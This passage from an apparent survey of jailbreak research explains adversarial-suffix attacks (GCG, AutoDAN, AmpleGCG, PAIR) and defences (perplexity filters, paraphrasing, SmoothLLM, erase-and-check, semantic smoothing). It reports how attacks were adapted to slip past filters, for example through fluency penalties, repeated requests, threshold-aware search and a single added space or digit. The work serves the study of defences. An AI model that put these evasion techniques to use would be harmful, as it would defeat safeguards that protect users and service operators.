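That rate does not apply to every language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests, their filter blocked 69% of the Finnish versions, 52% of the Polish, 38% of the French and 29% of the German, against 0.3% of the English originals. It blocked almost none in Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They describe these rates as relatively low, but no service could reject nearly a third of its German messages. They built the filter from a collection of text that is officially English only, so a service with users in many countries would need to build its filter from a broader collection.

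### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A service can also rewrite every message, which avoids the need for a threshold. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each message before the protected model received it. The paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request but usually drops the suffix, because the suffix is meaningless.

Retokenisation changes how the software divides text into tokens without changing the text. A tokeniser normally builds long tokens by joining smaller pieces. Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of these joins at random, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The model no longer receives the exact tokens that GCG chose. SmoothLLM, a defence from the following month, randomly changes the characters in the text.

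| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | GCG, retokenised | Request alone, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | not tested | 95% |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | not tested | 78% | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little with Alpaca, which answered 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack. Alpaca's results improved slightly because GPT-3.5, which wrote the paraphrases, sometimes returned a refusal instead. Retokenisation was a much weaker defence. It even made Vicuna more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix (11%, up from 6%). Jain and colleagues suspected that safety training had not prepared the models to refuse text divided in unusual ways.

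Paraphrasing and retokenisation both made the models' answers to ordinary instructions worse. Paraphrasing reduced scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of such instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's score from 54.4% to 47.6%.

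An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find an input that made Llama 2 7B, acting as the paraphraser, return a chosen ten-token string exactly. The attack required access to the paraphraser's weights, and they expected it to be much harder against a secret paraphraser.

### Suffixes that read smoothly

Jain and colleagues also tried to evade their own perplexity filter. They added a fluency penalty to GCG's loss, so that the search minimised

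$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the usual loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ rises with the suffix's perplexity and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha=0.1$, almost all the suffixes passed the whole-message filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. A larger $\alpha$ made the suffixes useless as attacks. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, raising success without a filter from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers, because searching over text is so difficult. They added that a better search method could change this.

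The next month, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced an attack that produces readable text. In *AutoDAN*, they argued that GCG is badly suited to this because it edits a string of fixed length, and changing an early word can spoil everything after it. AutoDAN writes the suffix from left to right, looking at each position for a token that is both probable after the preceding text and useful to the attack. The attack has a lot of influence on the choice where grammar allows many words, but little where only one continuation makes sense.

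Zhu and colleagues set their filter's threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. They tested universal suffixes on Vicuna 7B:

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96% | 0% | 287,884 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 87% | 21% | 1,143 |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 88% | 12 |

AutoDAN's suffixes had lower perplexity than most user prompts, whose median was 126. A filter strict enough to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60% would have blocked over 90% of harmless messages. The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because Zhu and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. They found that this rule overstated success on Vicuna by about ten points, which is far too little to change the comparison.

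The readable suffixes also transferred better. Suffixes found on Vicuna alone succeeded 59% of the time on GPT-3.5 behind Microsoft's content filters, compared with 13% for GCG. Many resembled jailbreaks that people write, for instance by moving the request into a fictional setting, even though the search started from nothing. By requiring only that the text be probable, Zhu and colleagues automated a kind of attack that perplexity filters had never been able to stop.

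Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the same name, *AutoDAN*, for a different attack published in the same month. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak and repeatedly recombines and rewords variants of it, keeping the most successful. On Llama 2 7B, a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate from 45% to zero, but this attack still succeeded 61% of the time. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 39% of the time despite the filter, so even suffixes that were not adapted to evade the filter sometimes get past it.

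*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) produced suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG, and filters tuned to catch GCG missed them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), engineers working on Google's Gemini found that a perplexity filter stopped gibberish prompt injections extremely well but did poorly against readable ones. They noted that such a filter may need almost no extra computation, since the model already computes token probabilities.

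### Suffixes in bulk

Another response to filters was to generate suffixes faster. A GCG run tries thousands of strings and normally keeps only the one with the lowest loss, although many of the others also work. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) collected these other working suffixes and trained a language model on them to write new ones for any request, so the attacker no longer needs a new search each time. The training data contained 200 working suffixes for each request, according to the follow-up *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024).

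Liao and Sun evaded a whole-message perplexity filter, even though their suffixes are still gibberish, by repeating the request, which lowers the average perplexity as in the earlier example. Their attack kept a high success rate against Llama 2 7B, while ordinary GCG's rate fell to zero and AutoDAN's was 42%. GCG could use the same trick, though less efficiently. A windowed filter should in principle be harder to evade by repetition, because some windows still contain only the suffix.

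### Every attack under the same limit

These comparisons favour readable attacks partly because nobody had adapted GCG well to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to their N-gram filter, which scores pairs of neighbouring tokens, and ran them on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models. Their version of GCG considers only token swaps that keep the message below the filter's threshold, so it no longer has to balance two goals in one loss.

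| Attack | What it adds or changes | Average success, no filter | Average success, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Fixed template and a suffix found by random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Suffix found with gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Reworded handwritten jailbreak | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Request rewritten by another language model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Readable suffix built token by token | 10% | 10% |

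The filter cut the success rates of GCG and PRS to about zero when the attacks were not adapted to it. After adaptation, their success rates fell by only a few percentage points on average, and they still succeeded more often than attacks designed to be readable. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the failed attempts of 2023 had given a false sense of security.

The result is much stronger for PRS than for GCG. GCG leads AutoDAN by only five points, and AutoDAN did better on several models, including Gemma 2 2B, where it succeeded 50% of the time against GCG's 30%. PRS also benefits from its template, so the comparison does not isolate the value of an optimised suffix, but it does show that an attack can remain mostly effective without the rarest token pairs. Against Llama 2 7B, the original PRS relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion-token collection. The adapted version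 hardly used them, and its success rate fell from 82% to 63%. On Llama 3.1 8B, where the original suffixes already contained more common pairs, the rate fell only from 97% to 96%.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it until it rejected 5% of ordinary text, attackers using PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

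Boreiko and colleagues also replaced the N-gram score with Llama 2's own perplexity, as in the filters of Jain and colleagues. The adapted attack again succeeded, on 62% of a sample of 50 requests, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Jain and colleagues had argued that requiring extra computation protects models, because attackers have limited budgets. Boreiko and colleagues replied that it mainly makes a weak defence look strong to researchers who stop their tests too early. For models of this size, the reply is more convincing, because the attack took roughly $2\times10^{17}$ operations per request, which a current data-centre chip can perform in less than an hour.

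### Removing the suffix

Other filters try to find the suspicious part of a message. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposed judging each token by its probability and the tokens around it, instead of giving the whole message one score. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, did not use perplexity. They reasoned that if a model can learn to write suffixes, as AmpleGCG did, another can learn to recognise them.

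Khachaturov and Mullins's filter, ASF, splits a message into sentence-like segments, and a small classifier labels each one as ordinary text or part of a suffix. ASF deletes the suspicious segments and passes the rest to the protected model, which still has to refuse the remaining request. To train the classifier, they combined about 419,000 suffixes from GCG, AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus with harmless instructions and used roughly 70% of this data. In the tests below, the attacker had 20 suffixes for each request and needed only one to work.

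| Model and source of suffixes | Success without ASF | Success with ASF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract gives the remaining success rate as below 4%, which is clearly not true of GPT-3.5. In one failure on that model, ASF removed the gibberish but left two ordinary words from the start of the suffix, which were enough for the attack to succeed. ASF removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases and deleted the entire message in 2.9%. It also reduced the success rate of AmpleGCG's repetition trick on GPT-3.5 from 80% to 18%.

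ASF needs only about 1.7 GB of memory, and it barely changed scores on mathematics and factual questions. Scores on two tests of common-sense reasoning fell by 3% to 5%. The main weakness of the evidence is that the test suffixes came from the same generators as the training data. Khachaturov and Mullins did not attack ASF with suffixes designed to evade its classifier, and they acknowledge that ASF may miss attacks without a recognisable suffix. A fluent suffix like AutoDAN's would be an obvious way to test this.

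### Paraphrasing in 2026

Paraphrasing does not depend on recognising gibberish, so it might work against a wider range of attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested handwritten attacks, not GCG suffixes, on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation, which includes ciphers, spaced-out letters and digits in place of letters, had the highest success rate. A judge model rated 62% of the replies to it as at least partly harmful, but only 7% as fully harmful.

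They then tested defences on two of the models, with ten obfuscated and ten role-play prompts. Each model paraphrased its own input. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral 7B the rate rose from 50% to 60%. That increase is only two prompts and could easily be chance, but paraphrasing clearly did not protect Mistral as it did Llama.

Niloy and Rahaman suggest that rewriting may remove wording that helps a model refuse. Another possible reason is that Mistral refuses less to begin with. In the main experiment, it gave at least partly harmful replies to 46% of undisguised requests, while Llama 3.1 gave none. Removing a disguise would then help Llama much more, as paraphrasing helped Vicuna in 2023 but did little for Alpaca.

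The size of Llama's improvement is uncertain because the defence tests used a phrase-matching judge that missed refusals containing curly apostrophes. In the main experiment, this judge wrongly counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. By the same judge, a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests in any disguise reduced attack success to 5% on Llama and 10% on Mistral. A filter that looked for odd characters and mixed scripts made no difference on either model. Niloy and Rahaman call it a perplexity filter, although it does not calculate perplexity.

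## Perturbing or erasing the input, and what can be proved (from autumn 2023)

Filters and paraphrasing had test results but no proofs, so nobody could say how well they would work against future attacks. In September and October 2023, two groups proposed defences with certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can defeat the defence. Both defences work on altered copies of the user's message. SmoothLLM changes characters at random and takes a vote on the model's responses, while erase-and-check deletes tokens and runs a safety filter on what remains.

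Voting over altered copies comes from image classification, where researchers call it randomised smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Researchers can prove that no change an attacker makes below a certain size will alter the result. Proofs for language models have needed stronger assumptions or tighter limits.

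### SmoothLLM step by step

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, started from the observation that GCG suffixes break easily. The search picks exact tokens, and changing a few characters produces different tokens, but a person's request usually remains understandable despite a few typos. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut both rates to below 1%.

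The defence uses this difference as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the message, for instance ten.
2. In each copy, pick $q$ per cent of the characters at random and replace each with a random character.
3. Have the model reply to every copy.
4. Use a judge to mark each reply as harmful or harmless, and take a majority vote. A tie counts as harmless.
5. Return one of the replies on the winning side, chosen at random.

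With $q=10$, "Recommend a good novel" might become "Recomm7nd a gooq novel". The changes can fall anywhere in the message because the service can't detect whether there is a suffix or where it begins. Robey and colleagues also tried inserting extra characters and overwriting one continuous patch.

### The guarantee

The proof is a counting argument that assumes each suffix stops working once enough of its characters change. Robey and colleagues call a suffix $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters differ from the original, and succeeds otherwise.

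Let the message have $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and let the defence pick $M$ positions at random. The probability that exactly $i$ of them fall in the suffix is

$$h(i)=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick $i$ positions inside the suffix and the rest outside it, and the denominator counts all ways to pick $M$ positions. (Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ for the first term, apparently by mistake. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use the standard count given here.) A random replacement can also happen to be the character that was already there. With an alphabet of $v$ characters, a replacement differs from the old character with probability $r=1-1/v$, so the chance that one altered copy breaks the suffix is

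$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}h(i)\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}\,r^{j}(1-r)^{i-j}$$

The copies are independent, so the vote works like $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. The defence fails only if more than half of the tosses are tails. If $s$ is the number of tails, the chance that it holds is therefore

$$P(\text{defence holds})=1-\sum_{s>N/2}\binom{N}{s}(1-\alpha)^{s}\,\alpha^{N-s}$$

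With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, the attack succeeds only if it survives in six or more copies, which has a probability of 0.6%.

An $\alpha$ of about 0.8 is realistic if the assumption is true. The average attack message for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the message means changing 16 characters, and about nine of those fall in the suffix. The formulas then give these results, with an alphabet of 100 characters:

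| Changes that break the suffix ($k$) | Chance that one copy breaks it | Chance that the defence holds with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 79% | 99% |
| 9 | 62% | 86% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% |

The guarantee falls sharply between eight and ten changes because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Once $\alpha$ is below one half, extra copies help the attacker. For a suffix that breaks only at ten changes, using twenty copies instead of ten would lower the defence's chance of success from 39% to under 30%. The service could change more characters instead, but this also makes harmless messages harder to read.

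### Results, cost and ordinary answers

With random replacement and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies cut the rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Some of the paper's main results use the best of several settings for each model, which makes the defence look slightly better than it is.

In a comparison at one fixed setting, averaged over four models, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time against both SmoothLLM and a simple perplexity filter, which needs far less computation. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request. PAIR's average success rate was 53% without a defence, 36% with the filter and 21% with SmoothLLM, but on Vicuna it still succeeded 47% of the time against SmoothLLM. One would expect SmoothLLM to be weaker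 against PAIR than against GCG, since a persuasive story doesn't depend on exact characters.

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, found even less protection in the same situation. With ten copies and 10% of characters changed, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell only from 84% to 66%. They also cite results from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, for the attack that combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search. SmoothLLM stopped this attack completely on Llama 2, but the attack still succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna. Robey and colleagues had reported success rates near zero for the same attack. The results possibly differ because the attack relies mainly on the template on Vicuna, and a template can still work when it contains typos.

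Robey and colleagues also tried to attack their own defence. GCG can't compute gradients through random character changes, so they attacked a substitute for SmoothLLM that adds randomness to the tokens instead, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result rules out one way of adapting the attack but gives little evidence about PAIR or other attacks that don't need gradients.

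The service must generate $N$ replies for every message. Robey and colleagues argue that this takes little compute, because GCG makes about 256,000 model queries to find a suffix and SmoothLLM makes at most about twenty to stop it. On their hardware, a defended reply took around four seconds and a GCG run took 90 minutes or more. But an attacker can reuse a suffix after finding it once, whereas the service must generate the extra replies for every message, and nearly all messages are harmless.

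The effect on ordinary answers is a bigger problem. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with twenty copies and 5% of characters changed in a continuous patch. It fell to 55.1% with two copies and scattered changes. Hase and colleagues measured larger losses on Vicuna with 10% of characters changed. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 61.5% to 27.8%, and the share of instructions it followed exactly fell from 47% to 24%.

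Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the unaltered message after the vote, and report no loss on instruction following. But the rule as printed would return the model's answer to the unaltered attack whenever the model refused the altered copies, so it is unclear what they tested.

Too much noise can also distort the measurements. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The phrase-matching judge counted these replies as successful jailbreaks.

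### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that requires no assumption about how fragile a suffix is. It uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The service runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on, removing up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the service blocks the message.

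Suppose a service forbids questions about baking bread, and an attacker sends "How do I bake bread" followed by six tokens of gibberish. The gibberish may cause the filter to miss the full message. But once the service erases those six tokens, only "How do I bake bread" remains, and a filter that catches the plain question will catch it whichever tokens the attacker chose.

Let $F(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags the request $P$ and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be the result of the whole procedure. For any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

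$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[E(P+s)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[F(P)\right]$$

so the share of attacked requests that the procedure catches is at least the share of plain requests that the filter catches. To certify the defence, Kumar and colleagues therefore only had to test the filter on plain harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, caught 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, caught all 120 requests they had held back for testing. These rates hold against every suffix within the limit, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

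The protection comes from the erasing, not from the strength of the filter. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter alone, twelve added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. The perfect score on plain requests is partly due to an easy test, because the other 400 AdvBench requests were in the training data and the set is repetitive.

Kumar and colleagues also found that a majority vote over the same erased versions could not guarantee protection against a suffix longer than half the erasing limit. The filter might pass every version that still contains part of the suffix, and those versions could form the majority. Erase-and-check avoids this by blocking a message if the filter flags any version, but a single false alarm is then enough to block a harmless message.

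### The number of checks and false positives

For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter has to check 21 texts: the message itself and 20 shortened versions. An attacker can also put the extra tokens elsewhere. If they form one block of up to three tokens at an unknown place in a 20-token message, there are 20 possible single tokens to erase, 19 pairs and 18 triples, which makes 58 checks with the message itself. If the three tokens can be scattered, the service must try every combination:

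$$\binom{20}{0}+\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3}=1+20+190+1140=1351$$

Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless text with probability $f$ and the errors are independent, it blocks a harmless message with probability $1-(1-f)^c$ after $c$ checks. At $f=0.1\%$, this gives:

| Attack covered | Checks | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 2.1% |
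| One block of up to 3 tokens in a 20-token message | 58 | 5.6% |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens in a 20-token message | 1,351 | 74% |

Real errors are not independent, because the shortened versions resemble each other. But some harmless messages look more harmful when shortened. Erasing the end of "How do I steal the show at my sister's wedding?" can leave "How do I steal". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by adding shortened harmless prompts, labelled safe, to DistilBERT's training data. DistilBERT then passed about 98% of harmless messages in the suffix test and 99.2% when the service erased up to six scattered tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, passed 97% in the suffix test, but its accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

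The computation grows just as quickly. Covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per message even with the small DistilBERT filter, compared with 0.3 seconds for two. A faster version of the suffix defence checks a random 30% of the shortened texts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the filter. It has no certificate, because it may skip the shortened text that contains only the original harmful prompt.

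The harmless prompts in these tests were short questions written by ChatGPT, such as a request to describe Marie Curie's life. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that erase-and-check reduced performance much more on more varied instructions. Llama 2's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 90.4% to 56.4%, a loss that a service could not accept, whatever the certificate guaranteed. They attribute losses of this kind to false positives.

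### When the breaking-point assumption fails

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested SmoothLLM's assumption by changing more and more characters in GCG suffixes and counting how many attacks still worked. If every suffix had a breaking point, the success rate would eventually reach zero. Instead it declined along a curve and levelled off. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

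where $k$ is the number of changed characters. On this curve, about 1.3% of attacks survive any number of changes. With a continuous patch, the fitted floor was 4.3%.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that one copy breaks the suffix then satisfies

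$$\alpha\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}h(i)$$

and the vote works as before. In their example, a company accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. The curve falls below 5% at $k=5.49$, so the company uses $k=6$. For a 240-character message with a 100-character suffix, they find that ten copies with 10% of characters changed are enough for a 95% guarantee.

This fits the data better, but it makes the certificate a weaker guarantee. The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from suffixes that GCG produced without optimising against the defence, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers don't adapt to it. An attacker who searches for suffixes that still work after typos would change the curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or larger models.

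Another weakness of the estimate is that it uses a success rate pooled over many suffixes. Suppose that 10% of attacks survive heavy changes. If every suffix survives in a tenth of its copies, a vote over ten copies stops almost all of them. But if a tenth of the suffixes survive in every copy and the rest never do, the vote stops 90%, however many copies the service makes. The pooled rate is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the optimistic answer for both.

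### Longer attacks and reworded requests

Erase-and-check doesn't depend on suffixes being fragile, but its guarantee covers only suffixes of up to $d$ tokens. With $d=20$, a 21-token suffix leaves at least one token of gibberish in every version the filter checks. The filter may still recognise the request as harmful, but the proof no longer guarantees it, and attackers can choose a suffix longer than $d$.

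If the service defends only against suffixes, it can raise the limit with fairly little computation, since covering 200 tokens would take 201 checks. Covering one block of up to 200 tokens anywhere in a 300-token message would take 40,101. Readable jailbreaks often put the request in the middle of a story. The added text before and after it counts as two insertions, and each further insertion multiplies the number of checks.

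The certificate also applies only if the original request is still there word for word. If an attacker replaces words with synonyms, translates the request or scrambles its letters, as in a noise-based jailbreak, erasing can't recover the text on which the filter was accurate. The proof still guarantees that adding a suffix can't hide a reworded request that the filter would catch on its own. But the attacker can keep rewording the request until the filter misses it even without a suffix. Kumar and colleagues list certificates for altered requests as future work.

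Tests by Ji and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They ran AutoDAN, the attack that rewords handwritten jailbreaks, directly against Vicuna with erase-and-check in place. It succeeded on 60% of requests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack lies outside the theorem's conditions.

### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues kept SmoothLLM's vote but replaced the typos with rewriting. The protected model itself changes each copy in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating it into French, summarising it, paraphrasing it, or laying it out with headings and lists. The best choice depends on the message, so they trained a small network to choose. Spell-checking barely affects an ordinary question but damages gibberish, while a summary can remove the fictional setting from a persuasive jailbreak.

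They tested the defences on 50 requests from AdvBench. The results below are for Vicuna 13B. "Stored" attacks are prompts made for the undefended model, and "fresh" attacks ran against the defended one.

| Defence | GCG, stored | PAIR, stored | AutoDAN, stored | PAIR, fresh | AutoDAN, fresh | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
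| SmoothLLM, random replacement | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Semantic smoothing blocked most stored attacks and barely affected ordinary answers. Much of this was due to the trained chooser. When the software picked among the seven changes at random, stored PAIR prompts succeeded 44% of the time instead of 20%, and the AlpacaEval score fell to 68.2%. The chooser's training data included other GCG and PAIR prompts, which may have helped it against those attacks, but it also did well on AutoDAN and AlpacaEval, which it had not trained on.

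The defence looks much weaker against the fresh attacks, which are a harder test. AutoDAN succeeded 42% of the time on Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2, even though nobody had redesigned it to survive rewriting. The defence also has no certificate. The voting formula still applies, but nobody can derive $\alpha$ for a new attack because there is no way to measure how far a paraphrase is from the original.

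When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the gibberish suffix in only 17. In the others it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, for example to answer in a cheerful tone, as a poem or in the format of a software test. Given one of the model's replies and two such paraphrases, people picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the suffixes had some meaning for Vicuna, and a paraphrase could preserve part of it. Even so, with paraphrasing alone and a vote, GCG succeeded on only 12% of requests.

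### Noise on embeddings

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hase and colleagues add noise to the embeddings, which allows smaller changes than replacing whole characters. Their method, RESTA, makes ten noisy versions of the user's message. The model predicts the next token of the reply from each version, then RESTA adds the most common prediction to the reply, and all ten versions continue from there. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the reply from the original message, without noise. Adding noise only for the opening is enough because a reply that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

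RESTA needs no judge or second model and takes less computation than SmoothLLM, which generates ten full replies, but it requires access to the model's internals. It reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 9%, while the AlpacaEval score fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate to 7% but cut the AlpacaEval score to 27.8%. The kind of noise matters. When Hase and colleagues kept the token-by-token vote but used random characters instead of embedding noise, GCG still succeeded 44% of the time.

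Readable attacks were again harder to stop. PAIR succeeded 50% of the time at a noise level that hardly affected the AlpacaEval score, and 30% of the time at a higher level that reduced the score to 50.3%. Exact instruction following fell more than the AlpacaEval score, from 47% to 27.5% at the higher level. All the attacks were stored prompts, and Hase and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept and give no certificate.

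### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of the rewrites from semantic smoothing before the model answers it. The changes are meant to break the attack, and the repair gives the model normal text. Lin and colleagues report that this protects better than earlier defences and harms ordinary answers less.

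The guarantee in their title is a condition that applies to any such vote. To hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote needs

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

For a 99% guarantee with ten copies, this requires each copy to break the attack with probability 0.98. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula shows that about 0.78 is enough. More importantly, the condition doesn't determine $\alpha$ for a new attack. To estimate it, they assume that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the share of the text that the defence changes. This again assumes that suffixes are fragile, which would be false for an attack that survives both the changes and the repair.

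*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the assumption by considering every attack within a given distance of the original message and asking how low the average refusal rate over noisy copies of the attacked message could fall. The defender can measure how often the model refuses noisy copies of the original. In the worst case, those refusals fall on noisy texts that the attacked message would rarely produce. Finding this worst case is a version of the knapsack problem (choosing the best set of items for a bag of limited size), which standard algorithms solve.

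The certificate requires a strict bound on the probability of "sure" as the next token, which must stay below one divided by the vocabulary size, or about 0.003% for Llama 2. Below that level, "sure" can't be the most likely token, since at least one token must have a probability no lower than the average. Even then, the certificate covers only one compliant opening, and a harmful reply can start with another word.

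*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also looks for certificates that don't depend on a particular attack. It notes that the proofs for images rely on Gaussian noise, which has no clear equivalent for discrete tokens, and proposes a form of random removal instead.

A simplified calculation shows why random removal struggles with attacks as long as GCG's. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability $\beta$, and let $g$ be the average refusal rate over the resulting copies. If the attacker controls $d$ tokens, the defence hides all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and in those copies the attack has no effect. In the worst case it succeeds in all the others, so

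$$g(x_{\text{attacked}})\ \ge\ g(x)-(1-\beta^{d})$$

Even if the model refuses every copy of the original request, keeping the refusal rate above one half against a 20-token suffix requires $\beta^{20}>0.5$, which means hiding at least 96.6% of the tokens. In a 40-token message, that leaves fewer than two visible tokens on average. A model that refused based on so few tokens would also refuse many harmless messages.

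## Random noise without optimisation also weakens refusals (2024)

SmoothLLM works because a few random typos usually break an optimised suffix. In 2024, three groups found that small, unoptimised changes can also break refusals. An attacker who uses them needs no gradients, no model weights and hardly any skill.

### A space at the end of the template

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found by accident that an extra space could make Vicuna answer harmful requests. During another experiment, they had left the space at the end of the model's chat template, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They then tested the space on other models with 100 requests from AdvBench. The published version (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) added larger models and two commercial ones.

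| Model | Success without the space | Success with the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama 7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The researchers read 80 of the replies and found that it had classified 74 correctly, so its errors can't explain the largest increases.

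An ordinary user of a hosted service can't edit the template. Lin and colleagues present the added space as a way to study models, not as a practical attack, though they note that an engineer could easily add one by mistake. Some commercial services let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. Starting the reply with a space had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but starting it with a single digit raised the success rate from 0% to 28%. The same digit raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 19% to 58%.

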